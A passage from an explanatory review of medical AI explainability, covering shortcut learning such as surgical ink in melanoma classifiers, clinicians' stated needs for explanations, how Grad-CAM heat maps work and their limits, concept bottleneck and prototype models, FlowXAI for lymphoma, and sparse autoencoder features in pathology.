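Some later developers remove the obvious shortcuts before training. *Differentiation of COVID-19 from other types of viral pneumonia and severity scoring* (2025) describes a model that receives only the chest region of each X-ray. Its accuracy was 76.4%, against 71.8% for a consensus of radiologists. Cutting away the corners should remove most markers, but Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray identify its source, which suggests that some shortcuts remain.

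### Ink around a mole

Dermatologists often mark the skin beside a suspicious mole in violet surgical ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler and colleagues tested whether the ink affected a neural network already allowed as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas through a skin microscope, first without ink and then with it, and also cropped the images to remove the ink.

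| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 |

Since the moles were the same each time, the ink must account for most of the 41 extra false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suggest that doctors had marked melanomas more often than benign moles in the training images. The cropped images produced even fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so something else in the surrounding skin or the framing may also have raised scores.

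AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, because the network still ranked most melanomas above most moles, inked or not. Someone who looked only at AUC could have missed that more than half of the benign moles were now above the threshold. Winkler, Sies and Fink later reported a similar effect from scale bars, the small printed rulers in many skin images. Four types of bar cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9%.

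The researchers found this fault by deliberately comparing photographs. They also made heat maps, which linked the ink to the false alarms, but the photographs had already shown that the ink was responsible. Someone had to suspect the ink before the researchers could make this comparison.

### Auditing skin classifiers with altered images

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to be different for the output to change. It can help when nobody suspects a particular feature of misleading the model. For an image model, the explanation can be an image. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used such images to audit five skin-cancer classifiers, including two smartphone apps.

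For each classifier, the researchers trained generative models to produce two altered versions of a mole photograph, one that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. They trained the models to keep the images realistic and to change only what affected the classifier's output. Two dermatologists, working independently and without knowing which version was which, then judged which image in each pair looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. They reviewed thousands of images in all.

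The most common difference was darker pigment in the mole. Dermatologists treat darker pigment as a warning sign, and so did nearly all the classifiers. The exception was ModelDerm, an academic system. In images taken through a skin microscope, which its training did not include, it treated darker pigment as a sign that the mole was benign.

Hair, skin texture and the pinkness of the surrounding skin also affected scores, though they had little to do with the mole. One classifier, DeepDerm, scored pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma, one of the apps, scored them as more malignant. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of 20,260 real images by computer, and the scores moved in the directions the audit had indicated. A camera setting or a light bulb can change an image's colour in the same way, so it is hard to defend scores that depend on colour like this as diagnosis.

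In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin made all five classifiers more likely to predict "malignant". The effect was strongest in a classifier trained only on images of light skin. The audit can't show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to dim lighting, but either could disadvantage patients with dark skin.

It can be hard to tell which features count as wrong reasons. Guidelines for diagnosing melanoma don't mention brown spots on the surrounding skin, but these spots can indicate past sun exposure, which is a risk factor. Agreement with dermatologists is also an unreliable guide. The classifier Scanoma agreed with them most closely about which image in a pair looked malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate.

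An ordinary test had already shown that none of the five performed satisfactorily on a separate collection that included diverse skin tones and rare diseases. The audit added a list of possible causes, which a developer could act on.

The method depends on convincing altered images, and these have improved. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) reports that eye specialists could hardly distinguish altered images of the retina from real ones. The method also depends on experts who can describe the differences. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their dermatologists could have missed patterns that a classifier uses but that have no meaning to people.

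### Which faults testing can reveal

Testing at another hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. The link between hospital and pneumonia did not hold in Indiana, so the models' accuracy fell. Some shortcuts keep working at a new hospital. In the COVID-19 study, DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in much the same way in both of their datasets. The networks lost half their performance in Spain, and part of the remaining half may have come from positioning. They therefore conclude that only a minority of the networks' total performance came from signs of disease, though they did not measure that share directly.

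Zech and colleagues give a clearer example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A model that detects tubes could do well at every hospital and still miss newly arrived emergency patients who don't have a tube yet. Testing can reveal this fault, but only if it uses untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

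The asthma model could not be tested on patients with asthma and pneumonia who stayed at home, because researchers would have had to withhold care from them, which Caruana and colleagues note is usually unethical. Someone had to examine the reasons for its predictions instead, either by reading the model or, as London recommends, by asking how the data came about. Asking about the data also works for black boxes, but someone has to suspect that intensive care affected the data without first seeing a strange rule about asthma.

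Surgical ink is an intermediate case. A simple test shows whether a model relies on it, once someone thinks to check. Explanations are good for suggesting what to check but weaker as proof, which is why the COVID-19 researchers swapped markers and the dermatology team shifted colours before drawing conclusions.

An audit that finds nothing suspicious is only mildly reassuring. DREAM, a method in a 2024 paper listed by Stanford University, looks for the signals that let a model infer a demographic attribute from a medical image. The signals it identified explained about 42% of performance in dermatology and about 15% in radiology. The unexplained performance could easily involve a shortcut, and a hospital would then have to test the model on its own patients to catch it.

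## What evidence do clinicians ask for?

Auditors can search for shortcuts across thousands of images, but a clinician usually has little time to judge a single alert about a single patient. Researchers have asked clinicians what they would want to see beside the score in that situation. Most of these studies are small. In most of them, participants judged a tool they had never used on a real patient, so the findings are better evidence of what clinicians expect to need than of what they use in practice.

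### Imagined alerts in a children's hospital

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They asked the intensive-care clinicians to imagine that a model had warned of an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the emergency clinicians to imagine that a patient who seemed generally well had received a high-risk score on arrival. They then asked how the clinicians would judge the alert and what else they would want to know.

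Clinicians repeatedly asked for the features behind an individual patient's score, so that they could compare them with their own judgement, especially if the two conflicted. They also wanted to know which features mattered across patients. One junior intensive-care clinician said they could still use a bare number, but that "the weight of that variable is going to be less" than if they understood what it meant. This complaint is milder than those of some of the philosophers, since the clinician would still give the score some weight.

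Intensive-care clinicians also wanted to see the change in the patient's state that led to the prediction. A heart rate of 120 may need a different response if it was 80 an hour ago than if it has been 120 all day.

The clinicians wanted to know how certain each prediction was, as well as how accurate the model was overall. Many were already tired of false alarms, so they suggested that the model could report only predictions with very high certainty. This would interrupt them less often, but the model would also not flag some patients who were in danger.

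Clinicians' views on being shown similar past patients depended on the task. They thought such cases would be valuable when a model was helping them find a diagnosis, and some wanted to know what their colleagues had done for those patients and how it had turned out. They pointed out that two patients can reach the same outcome in very different ways, so it isn't obvious which patients count as similar.

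Clinicians under time pressure still wanted explanations, but much shorter ones. All four emergency clinicians described a department where "there are a thousand things going on at once". Seeing a few important features could direct their attention to the right patient, but they had no time to read about similar patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues also considered counterfactual explanations impractical in intensive care, where they would overload a clinician who has to act immediately.

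The researchers also propose that an explanation should affect what the clinician does next. They argue that listing a patient's age is unhelpful if the clinician would do the same at any age. This seems a little too strict, because seeing the age listed might help a clinician notice that the record has it wrong.

A sample of ten people who already knew something about machine learning can't show how common these wishes are. But the wishes are long-standing, since the physicians Teach and Shortliffe surveyed in the early 1980s also rated explanation above everything else.

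### Roles, specialties and experience

The Toronto interviews suggest that clinicians' needs differ between specialties, but the two groups considered different alerts, so the difference may come from the task rather than the specialty.

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians' needs varied with their role and the clinical situation, but they mostly wanted to know how to use an output and what to do about it. The AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. Developers who consult other developers when designing an explanation may therefore produce one that few clinicians want.

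Clinicians seem to want explanations more when cases are difficult. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, none of whom had used an AI-driven decision tool. Six of the 14 linked the need for an explanation to how complex the patient's condition or the decision was. One nurse said that assigning a patient to a bed needs little explanation, unlike diagnosing a pneumonia that might be mistaken for chronic lung disease. Two participants mentioned experience, and one of them, a senior nurse, thought junior staff needed explanations more because they were still learning.

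Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians first encounter a tool, and less once they know it. The Toronto clinicians also said they would keep using a tool only if it was repeatedly right about their own patients. An explanation may therefore partly substitute for a track record the clinician hasn't seen yet.

Judging an AI tool by personal experience would work well in intensive care, where clinicians find out within hours whether an alert was right. It would work less well in breast screening, because a radiologist who accepts a low score and doesn't recall a woman may not learn for years, if ever, that she had cancer. In screening, personal experience is therefore a poor substitute for an explanation or a proper test.

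Nurses and physicians may also differ in how much they value explanations. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed explanations to 39 nurses and physicians from two American health systems. After trying the explanations, physicians rated them as more important than nurses did.

### One mole and four kinds of evidence

Clinicians in these studies ask about four things: anomalies, known disease patterns, the weighting of evidence, and limits. To illustrate all four, suppose a model gives a mole a 20% chance of being a melanoma. Doctors commonly check moles against the ABCD criteria, which are asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour and a diameter above 6 mm.

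| Kind of evidence | What the clinician wants to know | An answer for this mole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anomalies | What is abnormal, and where? | There is a dark patch near the upper edge that was absent from last year's photograph. |
| Known disease patterns | Which recognised criteria or past cases does it match? | It meets three of the ABCD criteria, but its diameter is only 5 mm. |
| Evidence weighting | What counted for and against, and how much? | Colour tripled the odds, asymmetry and the border each doubled them, and the small diameter halved them. |
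| Limits | What did the model not see, and how sure is it? | It had one photograph and no family history, and its training data included few moles like this one. |

A dermatologist can check the first two answers by looking at the mole, but not whether colour tripled the odds, because that is a fact about the model. An unfaithful explanation could therefore describe the dark patch and irregular border correctly even though the model based its score on surgical ink.

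**Anomalies.** The studies cover anomalies in images least, since most of their tools work from vital signs and health records. The closest request is to see changes over time. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), which covers kidney medicine and obstetrics, one clinician described clicking on a point in time and immediately seeing the key measurements. A radiologist could check for changes in a similar way if the system marked a spiky mass on a mammogram and showed the same spot on the previous one.

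**Known disease patterns.** A list of the features behind a prediction doesn't explain why they matter medically. *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models* (Chari, Acharya and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of what clinicians might ask about a risk score, including "Why are you telling me that this risk is important?" The team's model predicted whether people newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes would develop chronic kidney disease within a year. Their prototype linked the patient, the prediction and its main features to passages from diabetes guidelines. Four medical experts reviewed it for 20 typical patients and found the links useful. The team expected less experienced primary-care physicians to benefit most.

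Physicians seem to want causes as well as matches. The news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario-based study in which physicians valued causal and mechanistic explanations. Users of Swartout's digitalis program had asked for much the same thing. When the model is a black box, the causal explanation usually has to come from medical knowledge outside it. A guideline can explain how high blood pressure damages the kidneys, but that doesn't show that the model used blood pressure for that reason.

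Brown and colleagues compared three ways of explaining their model's estimate of a hospital patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. Participants saw all three explanations for each of five synthetic patients.

- An attribution gave each measurement a number for how much it had raised or lowered the risk.
- A counterfactual explanation listed changes that would have taken the patient out of the top 5% of risk. In one example these were a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less extra oxygen and higher blood pressure.
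- A rule listed conditions that were enough to keep the patient in the top 5%, almost whatever the other measurements were. This is close to a sufficient reason, though the method makes a change in the prediction unlikely and not impossible.

All three types of explanation increased participants' trust in the model and their reported understanding of it. Attributions had the strongest effects, but clinicians may have preferred them simply because they showed more information. The attribution display included the five most important features plus any that the other two explanations had used, for an average of 5.6, while the counterfactuals and rules averaged 3.8 features or conditions.

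Nearly half of them wanted to see several types together. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), a survey in Bangladesh about risks in pregnancy, found the same preference among most of its 14 health professionals. Eleven preferred a combination of rules and feature contributions in each of two cases, and eight preferred it in a more complex case. All 14 had less than five years of clinical experience, so senior doctors may have different preferences.

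A clinician could also use the weights to correct a score. Suppose the model starts the invented mole at a 4% chance of melanoma, or odds of 1 to 24. The features in the table multiply those odds by 3 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 6, which gives 6 to 24, or 20%. If the dermatologist measures the mole at 8 mm across, the halving was a mistake. Without it, the odds are 12 to 24, or 33%. The larger diameter is also a warning sign, which would raise the chance further. This correction works only if the explanation is faithful and the model combines features this simply, which most black-box models don't.

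The Toronto clinicians wanted to know when a model lacked part of a patient's history, and they would accept a less accurate model if it was clear why it did worse. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes earlier interviews in which pathologists told Cai and colleagues that they wanted to know what data a prostate cancer tool was trained on and how conservative its decisions were. If a tool leans towards calling tissue cancerous, for example, a pathologist has more reason to double-check its positive results than its negative ones.

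*Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a systematic review, found that 14 of 16 articles on explainability stressed explanations given after the model produces its output, while only three dealt with what goes into the model before it runs. The review takes this as a sign of what health professionals care about most, but it may equally reflect what researchers chose to ask them.

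A risk score doesn't show how certain the estimate is. A 20% chance of melanoma could be based on thousands of similar moles or on a handful, and a dermatologist would be right to trust the estimate less in the second case.

### Wanting, trusting and deciding

Explanations can raise trust more than evidence of accuracy does. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, had 275 Spanish health professionals rate 16 scenarios that varied in eight respects. Explainability had a large effect on their trust (coefficient 0.63), while stated accuracy had a small one (0.10). Agreement within the clinical team (0.64) had about the same effect as explainability, and a familiar interface (0.71) had a larger one.

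Ríos-Díaz attributes 80.3% of the total effect to "process" signals such as these, and the rest to "outcome" signals such as accuracy. The split is less dramatic than it sounds, because five of the eight signals were process signals and would have accounted for 62.5% if all eight had mattered equally. The size of each effect also depends on how much that signal varied between scenarios. It is still a little worrying that a familiar interface had such a large effect, because familiarity has no bearing on whether the model is right about the patient.

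More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable. In Brown and colleagues' study, an expert had confirmed that all five patients seemed to be at high risk, as the model predicted. The participants had good reason to trust those predictions, but the study couldn't show whether the same explanations would have lowered their trust in a wrong one. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* warns that a persuasive explanation can create unwarranted trust, even in wrong advice.

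Clinicians may also tolerate explanations that point to the wrong thing. Rahman and colleagues showed participants two patients whose deterioration a model had correctly predicted, with two lists of the main factors behind each prediction. For one patient, the first list began with the vital sign that triggered the hospital's alarm, and the second list omitted it. Tonekaboni and colleagues had expected inconsistent explanations to damage trust, but the clinicians in Rahman's study were not very concerned, provided that the alert was accurate. On a real ward, clinicians would not yet know whether the alert was accurate. The tool gives up to eight hours' warning, and a clinician with only the second list might spend some of that time checking the wrong thing.

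Checking an explanation against the patient's data is a better basis for trust than finding it persuasive. The clinicians in the kidney and obstetrics study built trust through such checks, and the paper counts it as a benefit that they could "decouple their confidence from the model's raw accuracy". This is a benefit only if the checks catch the model's errors, since checks that miss them would still make the clinicians more confident.

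People can also make better decisions without feeling that they understand the AI better. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a controlled study in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. Participants decided better when they were shown how the AI had performed on earlier cases like the current one, especially when it was confident and wrong, but they did not report understanding the system better. If this holds for clinicians, a dermatologist might benefit from knowing how many similar moles with a score of 20% turned out to be melanomas, even if they would have asked for something else. Interviews and trust ratings measure whether clinicians want an explanation and trust it, but not whether it improves their decisions.

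## How can a system show what is abnormal and which disease it resembles?

A dermatologist who asks why a model gave a mole a score of 20% wants to know what is abnormal about the mole and which diagnosis the abnormality supports. The simplest approach is to leave the black-box model unchanged and mark the parts of the image that affected the score. Developers can also rebuild the model so that it must identify findings, or compare the image with past cases, before it reaches a diagnosis. Explanations from rebuilt models tend to reflect more accurately how the model reached its diagnosis, though they are less accurate than they appear.

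### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM is the usual way to make a heat map for a medical image, and *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* calls it the de facto standard. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it in *Grad-CAM* for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers measuring how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. In the last such layer of one standard network, the grid is 14 × 14.

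Grad-CAM then works as follows:

1. Choose a class, such as "cancer", and take the network's raw score for it.
2. Calculate the gradient, meaning how much the score would change if each number in each feature map rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients within each feature map. The average is that map's weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results together, and replace negative totals with zero.
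5. Stretch the resulting grid over the original image and colour it.

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each with four squares. One detects spiky edges and has the values 0, 4, 0 and 1. The other detects smooth edges and has the values 3, 0, 0 and 1. If the maps' weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the weighted totals for the four squares are −0.6, 2, 0 and 0.3. Grad-CAM replaces the −0.6 with zero, so the heat map has a bright second square and a faint fourth one. The first square is blank, so the clinician can't see that its smooth edge lowered the cancer score.

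The averaging in step 3 can also hide patterns that affect the score. If a pattern raises the score in one half of the image and lowers it equally in the other half, its weight is zero and it disappears from the heat map.

Selvaraju and colleagues accepted some of these losses for good reasons. Grad-CAM works on existing networks without retraining, and it is fast.

### Do heat maps depend on the model?

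A heat map that explains a model should change when someone breaks the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but can't use to learn anything about new images. They point out that if a heat map stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

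Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation failed. This method traces influence back to individual pixels and discards negative values along the way. Its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any trained model. A radiologist might see the outline of a tumour in such a map and conclude that the network found it, even though the outline comes from the image itself.

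Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two kinds of map together, also failed the randomisation tests. Selvaraju and colleagues had proposed it because Grad-CAM could locate a cat but left it unclear why the network had predicted "tiger cat" in particular. The combined map brought out the cat's stripes, but the tests suggest that it might have done so with a broken network too.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on artificial images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The paper also notes that nobody knows what the correct map for a real image would be. Passing the tests therefore shows that a map depends on the model, but not that it describes the model correctly.

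### Do heat maps agree with pathologists, or with each other?

Researchers also compare heat maps with outlines drawn by experts. Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, did this for three networks that detect breast cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue. The study measured overlap on 2,847 patches that pathologists had annotated. It divided the area marked by both the heat map and the pathologists by the total area marked by either.

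It also measured faithfulness by hiding each method's highest-ranked pixels a few at a time and recording the average drop in the predicted probability of cancer. A larger drop means the pixels mattered more to the network.

| Method | Overlap with pathologists (best network) | Average drop in probability (all networks) | Seconds per patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
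| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, averaged | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| LIME, square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |

Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM by weighting each position separately. LIME hides random parts of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the score. SHAP divides the score among the pixels.

Overlap with pathologists' outlines measures how plausible a map is, not how faithful, because the network may have used something other than the tumour they outlined. If a network relied on a smudge beside the tumour, a faithful map would mark the smudge and get a low overlap score.

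Hiding pixels is a better test of faithfulness, but an image with holes in it is unlike the training data, and the network may respond to the holes. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) similarly warns that tests that alter the input to a DNA model are informative only if the model remains reliable on altered inputs. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, arguing that a post hoc model of a black box is "either unfaithful, or its faithfulness is unknown". That seems too strong if it means that faithfulness can't be measured at all, since Costa da Silva's figures give some reason to prefer SHAP to Grad-CAM. But SHAP would be slow on a whole slide, taking about 39 hours for 10,000 patches at 14.2 seconds each.

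The methods' maps also differed somewhat from each other. Costa da Silva compared pairs of maps using the Dice score, which for two regions of equal size is the share of each region that lies inside the other. The average scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, so a pathologist who switched methods would see a noticeably but not completely different region. Costa da Silva suggests highlighting regions that at least two of the three most similar methods mark. This would filter out the quirks of a single method, but several methods might mark a region merely because it is conspicuous.

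These overlap figures cover only tumour patches that the networks classified correctly. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians also reviewed only heat maps for correctly classified chest X-rays, and found visible attention to artefacts in 9% of the 100 they looked at. Heat maps for wrong predictions might well look worse, and clinicians most need help catching those predictions.

Overlap can be higher in other tasks. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 CT images. The few lesions the maps missed or marked too weakly were typically faint or under 3 mm across. Small lesions are hard to locate on a coarse grid. If a scan is 350 mm wide, each square of a 14 × 14 grid is 25 mm wide.

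Many developers don't make even these checks. A review of AI for kidney stones, cited in *StoneXAI-Net*, warns that researchers often present heat maps without measuring their fidelity.

### Why a location is not a finding

Even a faithful heat map would not show which feature the network responded to. In the invented example, the bright square had a total of 2 because a spiky-edge value of 4 had a weight of 0.5. A surgical-ink detector with a value of 2 and a weight of 1 would have produced the same square. Grad-CAM adds the weighted feature maps together, so the heat map can't be used to tell spiky edges from surgical ink.

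A bright area over a mole on a heat map could mark dark pigment, an irregular border, a hair or ink. A clinician will probably assume it marks whatever they noticed there themselves. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, warn that heat maps carry a high risk of this kind of confirmation bias.

Displaying each feature map separately wouldn't help much, because real networks have hundreds of them and nobody has named the patterns they detect.

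### Findings first, diagnosis second

A concept bottleneck model is designed to base its prediction on named findings. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays. Its first stage scores the X-ray on ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs or narrowing of the joint space. Its second stage calculates the grade from those ten scores alone. Training it required X-rays that radiologists had labelled with both the findings and the grade.

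A radiologist can correct this model midway. Suppose the second stage were a simple formula:

severity = 0.5 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs

If the first stage gives 2 for narrowing and 3 for spurs, the severity is 2.9. A radiologist who sees that the "spurs" are an artefact can change the 3 to 0, which lowers the severity to 1.7. The real second stage for knees was a small neural network, so a radiologist couldn't read it like this formula. They could still change any of the ten numbers and see how the severity changed. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy improved substantially.

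Corrections work only if the diagnosis depends on the findings. Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the findings and the severity side by side. It was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. Its findings would look like reasons for the predicted severity, but changing one would have no effect on that prediction.

*Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that measures a mole's asymmetry by comparing it with its mirror image, and also measures the curvature of its border and the spread of its colours. Training then pulls the network's internal representation of each image towards these measurements. But the classifier uses this representation rather than the measurements themselves, so a dermatologist can't correct the asymmetry value and get a new diagnosis. Three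 dermatologists rated the system's interpretability at 4.60 out of 5, which is evidence that its reports are plausible, but not that they are faithful to how the classifier reached its diagnosis.

Information can also leak through a strict bottleneck. Suppose the first stage gives 0.81 for a bone spur when the X-ray comes from a hospital with many severe cases, and 0.79 otherwise. A radiologist would read both numbers as "spur present", but the second stage could learn to use the difference. This is most likely if the two stages are trained together, because training then adjusts the first stage in any way that improves the final prediction.

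Koh and colleagues' test on photographs of birds may show some leakage. Training the stages together, instead of one after the other, reduced errors in naming the species from 24.3% to 19.9%, while errors in the findings (such as wing colour) barely changed, from 3.4% to 3.1%. Developers can reduce the risk by training the second stage on the experts' own labels, so that it never learns from the small differences. For knees, this raised the typical error from 0.418 to 0.435 of a grade, which seems a small increase.

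Another check is to delete a finding and see whether the diagnosis changes. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) did this for a different knee-grading system. Without the evidence about joint space, the system graded none of the most severe knees correctly, down from 88%. Deleting the evidence about sclerosis (hardening of the bone) changed almost nothing. A report that listed sclerosis among the reasons for a grade would therefore be misleading, even if the X-ray clearly showed it.

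Mittmann and colleagues applied the bottleneck idea to prostate cancer. Pathologists grade this cancer by the shape and arrangement of its glands, using Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5, of which 5 is the most aggressive. Their model, GleasonXAI, labels areas of tissue with findings in pathologists' own terms, such as "cribriform" (sieve-like) glands. Each finding belongs to one pattern, so a simple lookup is enough to get from finding to pattern.

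Fifty-four pathologists in ten countries annotated the training data, with three annotating each of the 1,015 tissue images. They often disagreed. Agreement about the patterns within groups of three ranged from 0.23 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect agreement. The team kept the disagreement in the training labels. If two of three pathologists called an area cribriform, the model's target there was two-thirds. A clinician can then see which findings experts would dispute.

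### Similar past cases

A system can also show which disease an image resembles by displaying other images. In the simplest version, called retrieval, the network turns each image into a list of numbers and displays the past images whose lists are closest to the new image's, along with their confirmed diagnoses.

*Prediction of oxygen requirement in patients with COVID-19* describes a related method, an atlas of patches from chest X-rays. For each label, such as a particular abnormality, the atlas contains patches from training images to which the model had given a probability of at least 0.9. The developers arranged the patches on a two-dimensional map by the similarity of the model's representations of them. The atlas is useful for an audit because it shows what the model treats as typical of each label, but it could also include the model's confident mistakes, since patches were selected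 by the model's confidence.

The similar past cases a system retrieves may not reflect how it reached its prediction. It may match two mammograms because they came from the same scanner, while the cancer score depends on something else. A radiologist who sees five past cancers beside a new image may find them persuasive even if they played no part in the score.

Prototype networks partly solve this problem by making the comparison a step in the calculation. During training, the network learns prototypes, each tied to a patch of a training image. For a new mammogram, it measures how closely any part of the image matches each prototype, multiplies each match by a weight and adds up the results. In an invented example, a 0.9 match to a spiky mass with a weight of 2 would add 1.8 to the cancer score, and a 0.5 match to a smooth cyst with a weight of −1 would subtract 0.5. The radiologist could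 see both patches and both contributions.

These contributions are faithful because they are what the network adds up. But the network computes the matches through many unreadable layers. It might match a patch to the spiky mass because both are bright, and the display would look the same as if it had matched their spiky edges. This is close to the Toronto clinicians' worry that it isn't obvious which patients count as similar.

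Costa da Silva notes that prototype networks can be competitive in accuracy but require a new architecture and retraining. This is an obstacle for a hospital whose model is already approved.

### FlowXAI, a system that flags its own doubtful cases

*Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (Thrun, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowXAI, a program that uses readable rules similar to MYCIN's but learns them from data. It classifies lymphomas, which are cancers of white blood cells, from flow cytometry results. In this test, a laboratory adds fluorescent antibodies that stick to particular proteins on the surface of cells, then measures how brightly each cell glows as it passes a laser. The main dataset covers 19,493 blood samples, each with three tubes of 50,000 measurements.

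FlowXAI learns thresholds that divide the cells into populations. One population might be cells with high levels of the proteins CD19, CD5 and CD23, a typical profile of chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. A haematologist can plot the same cells and check that the population is there. FlowXAI uses separate sets of rules for each tube and each diagnostic question, and a decision tree combines their outputs. In order of clinical priority, the questions are whether there is a lymphoma, which broad group it belongs to, and which of the common types it is.

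The system flags doubtful samples at two points. The first is before diagnosis, when it compares the sample with the rest of the collection. For every pair of proteins, it plots one against the other, divides the plot into nine tiles, and calculates the share of cells in each tile. Eleven proteins make 55 pairs, which give 495 shares. If these differ too much from the usual values, the system marks the sample as atypical. Experts examined 100 of the marked samples and found that 96 had technical or biological alterations that would impair diagnosis. The method can't distinguish a spoiled sample from an unusual lymphoma, so a person still has to examine the marked samples.

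After diagnosis, FlowXAI reports how far its sets of rules agreed, as a number from 0 to 1.

| Label | Agreement score | Share of diagnoses that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | Exactly 0 or 1 | 94.3% |
| Probable | Up to 0.2, or 0.8 and above | 86.9% |
| Challenging | Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 79.5% |

The labels are informative enough that a laboratory could use them to decide which samples a specialist should review first. But about one in 18 "confident" diagnoses was wrong. The sets of rules were trained on the same patients, so they can all make the same mistake. The labels also depend somewhat on how the data happen to be split into training and test samples. Over 100 random splits, the share of samples labelled "confident" mostly ranged from 52% to 73%.

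Thrun and colleagues repeated the exercise with 638 samples from another laboratory, which used different antibodies. FlowXAI distinguished lymphoma from normal blood with 99% accuracy in typical samples it labelled "confident", 89% in "probable" ones and 69% in "challenging" ones. They had to retrain the system for the new antibodies, so the results are evidence that the method can work in another laboratory, but not that an already trained model would work there without retraining.

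Better rules can't settle some diagnoses. FlowXAI did well on normal samples, hairy cell leukaemia and diseases like chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, but much less well on follicular and mantle cell lymphoma. Thrun and colleagues attribute the weaker results mainly to the test, because the proteins it measures overlap too much between some diseases. In these cases, a doctor needs a tissue biopsy or genetic results more than a clearer explanation.

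### Readable features inside a trained network

Rules suit flow cytometry because each measurement already has a name. Since pixels have no names, researchers have started to look for nameable features inside networks trained on images.

A large pathology model turns each small tile of a tissue image into a list of numbers (1,536 of them in a model called UNI2-h). A single number rarely means anything clear to a person, because the model spreads each pattern over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites this list as a longer one in which most entries are zero. *SCALE* (2026) uses a standard version:

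z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = W′z + b′

error = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the original list, z is the new list of 12,288 features, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from z. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, W′, b and b′ to reduce the error. The first part of the error is large if the new list has lost information, and the second is large if many features are active. The result is a compromise in which a few active features describe each tile. A person can then look at the tiles that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what those tiles have in common.

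*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) applies this method to prostate cancer. Its autoencoder has 2,048 features, of which about 48 are active at any point in the tissue. The researchers named 69 of the features by using the GleasonXAI annotations to match them to findings. To map cribriform glands, for example, the system adds up the 24 cribriform features at each point. Unlike a Grad-CAM heat map, the resulting map shows a single named finding.

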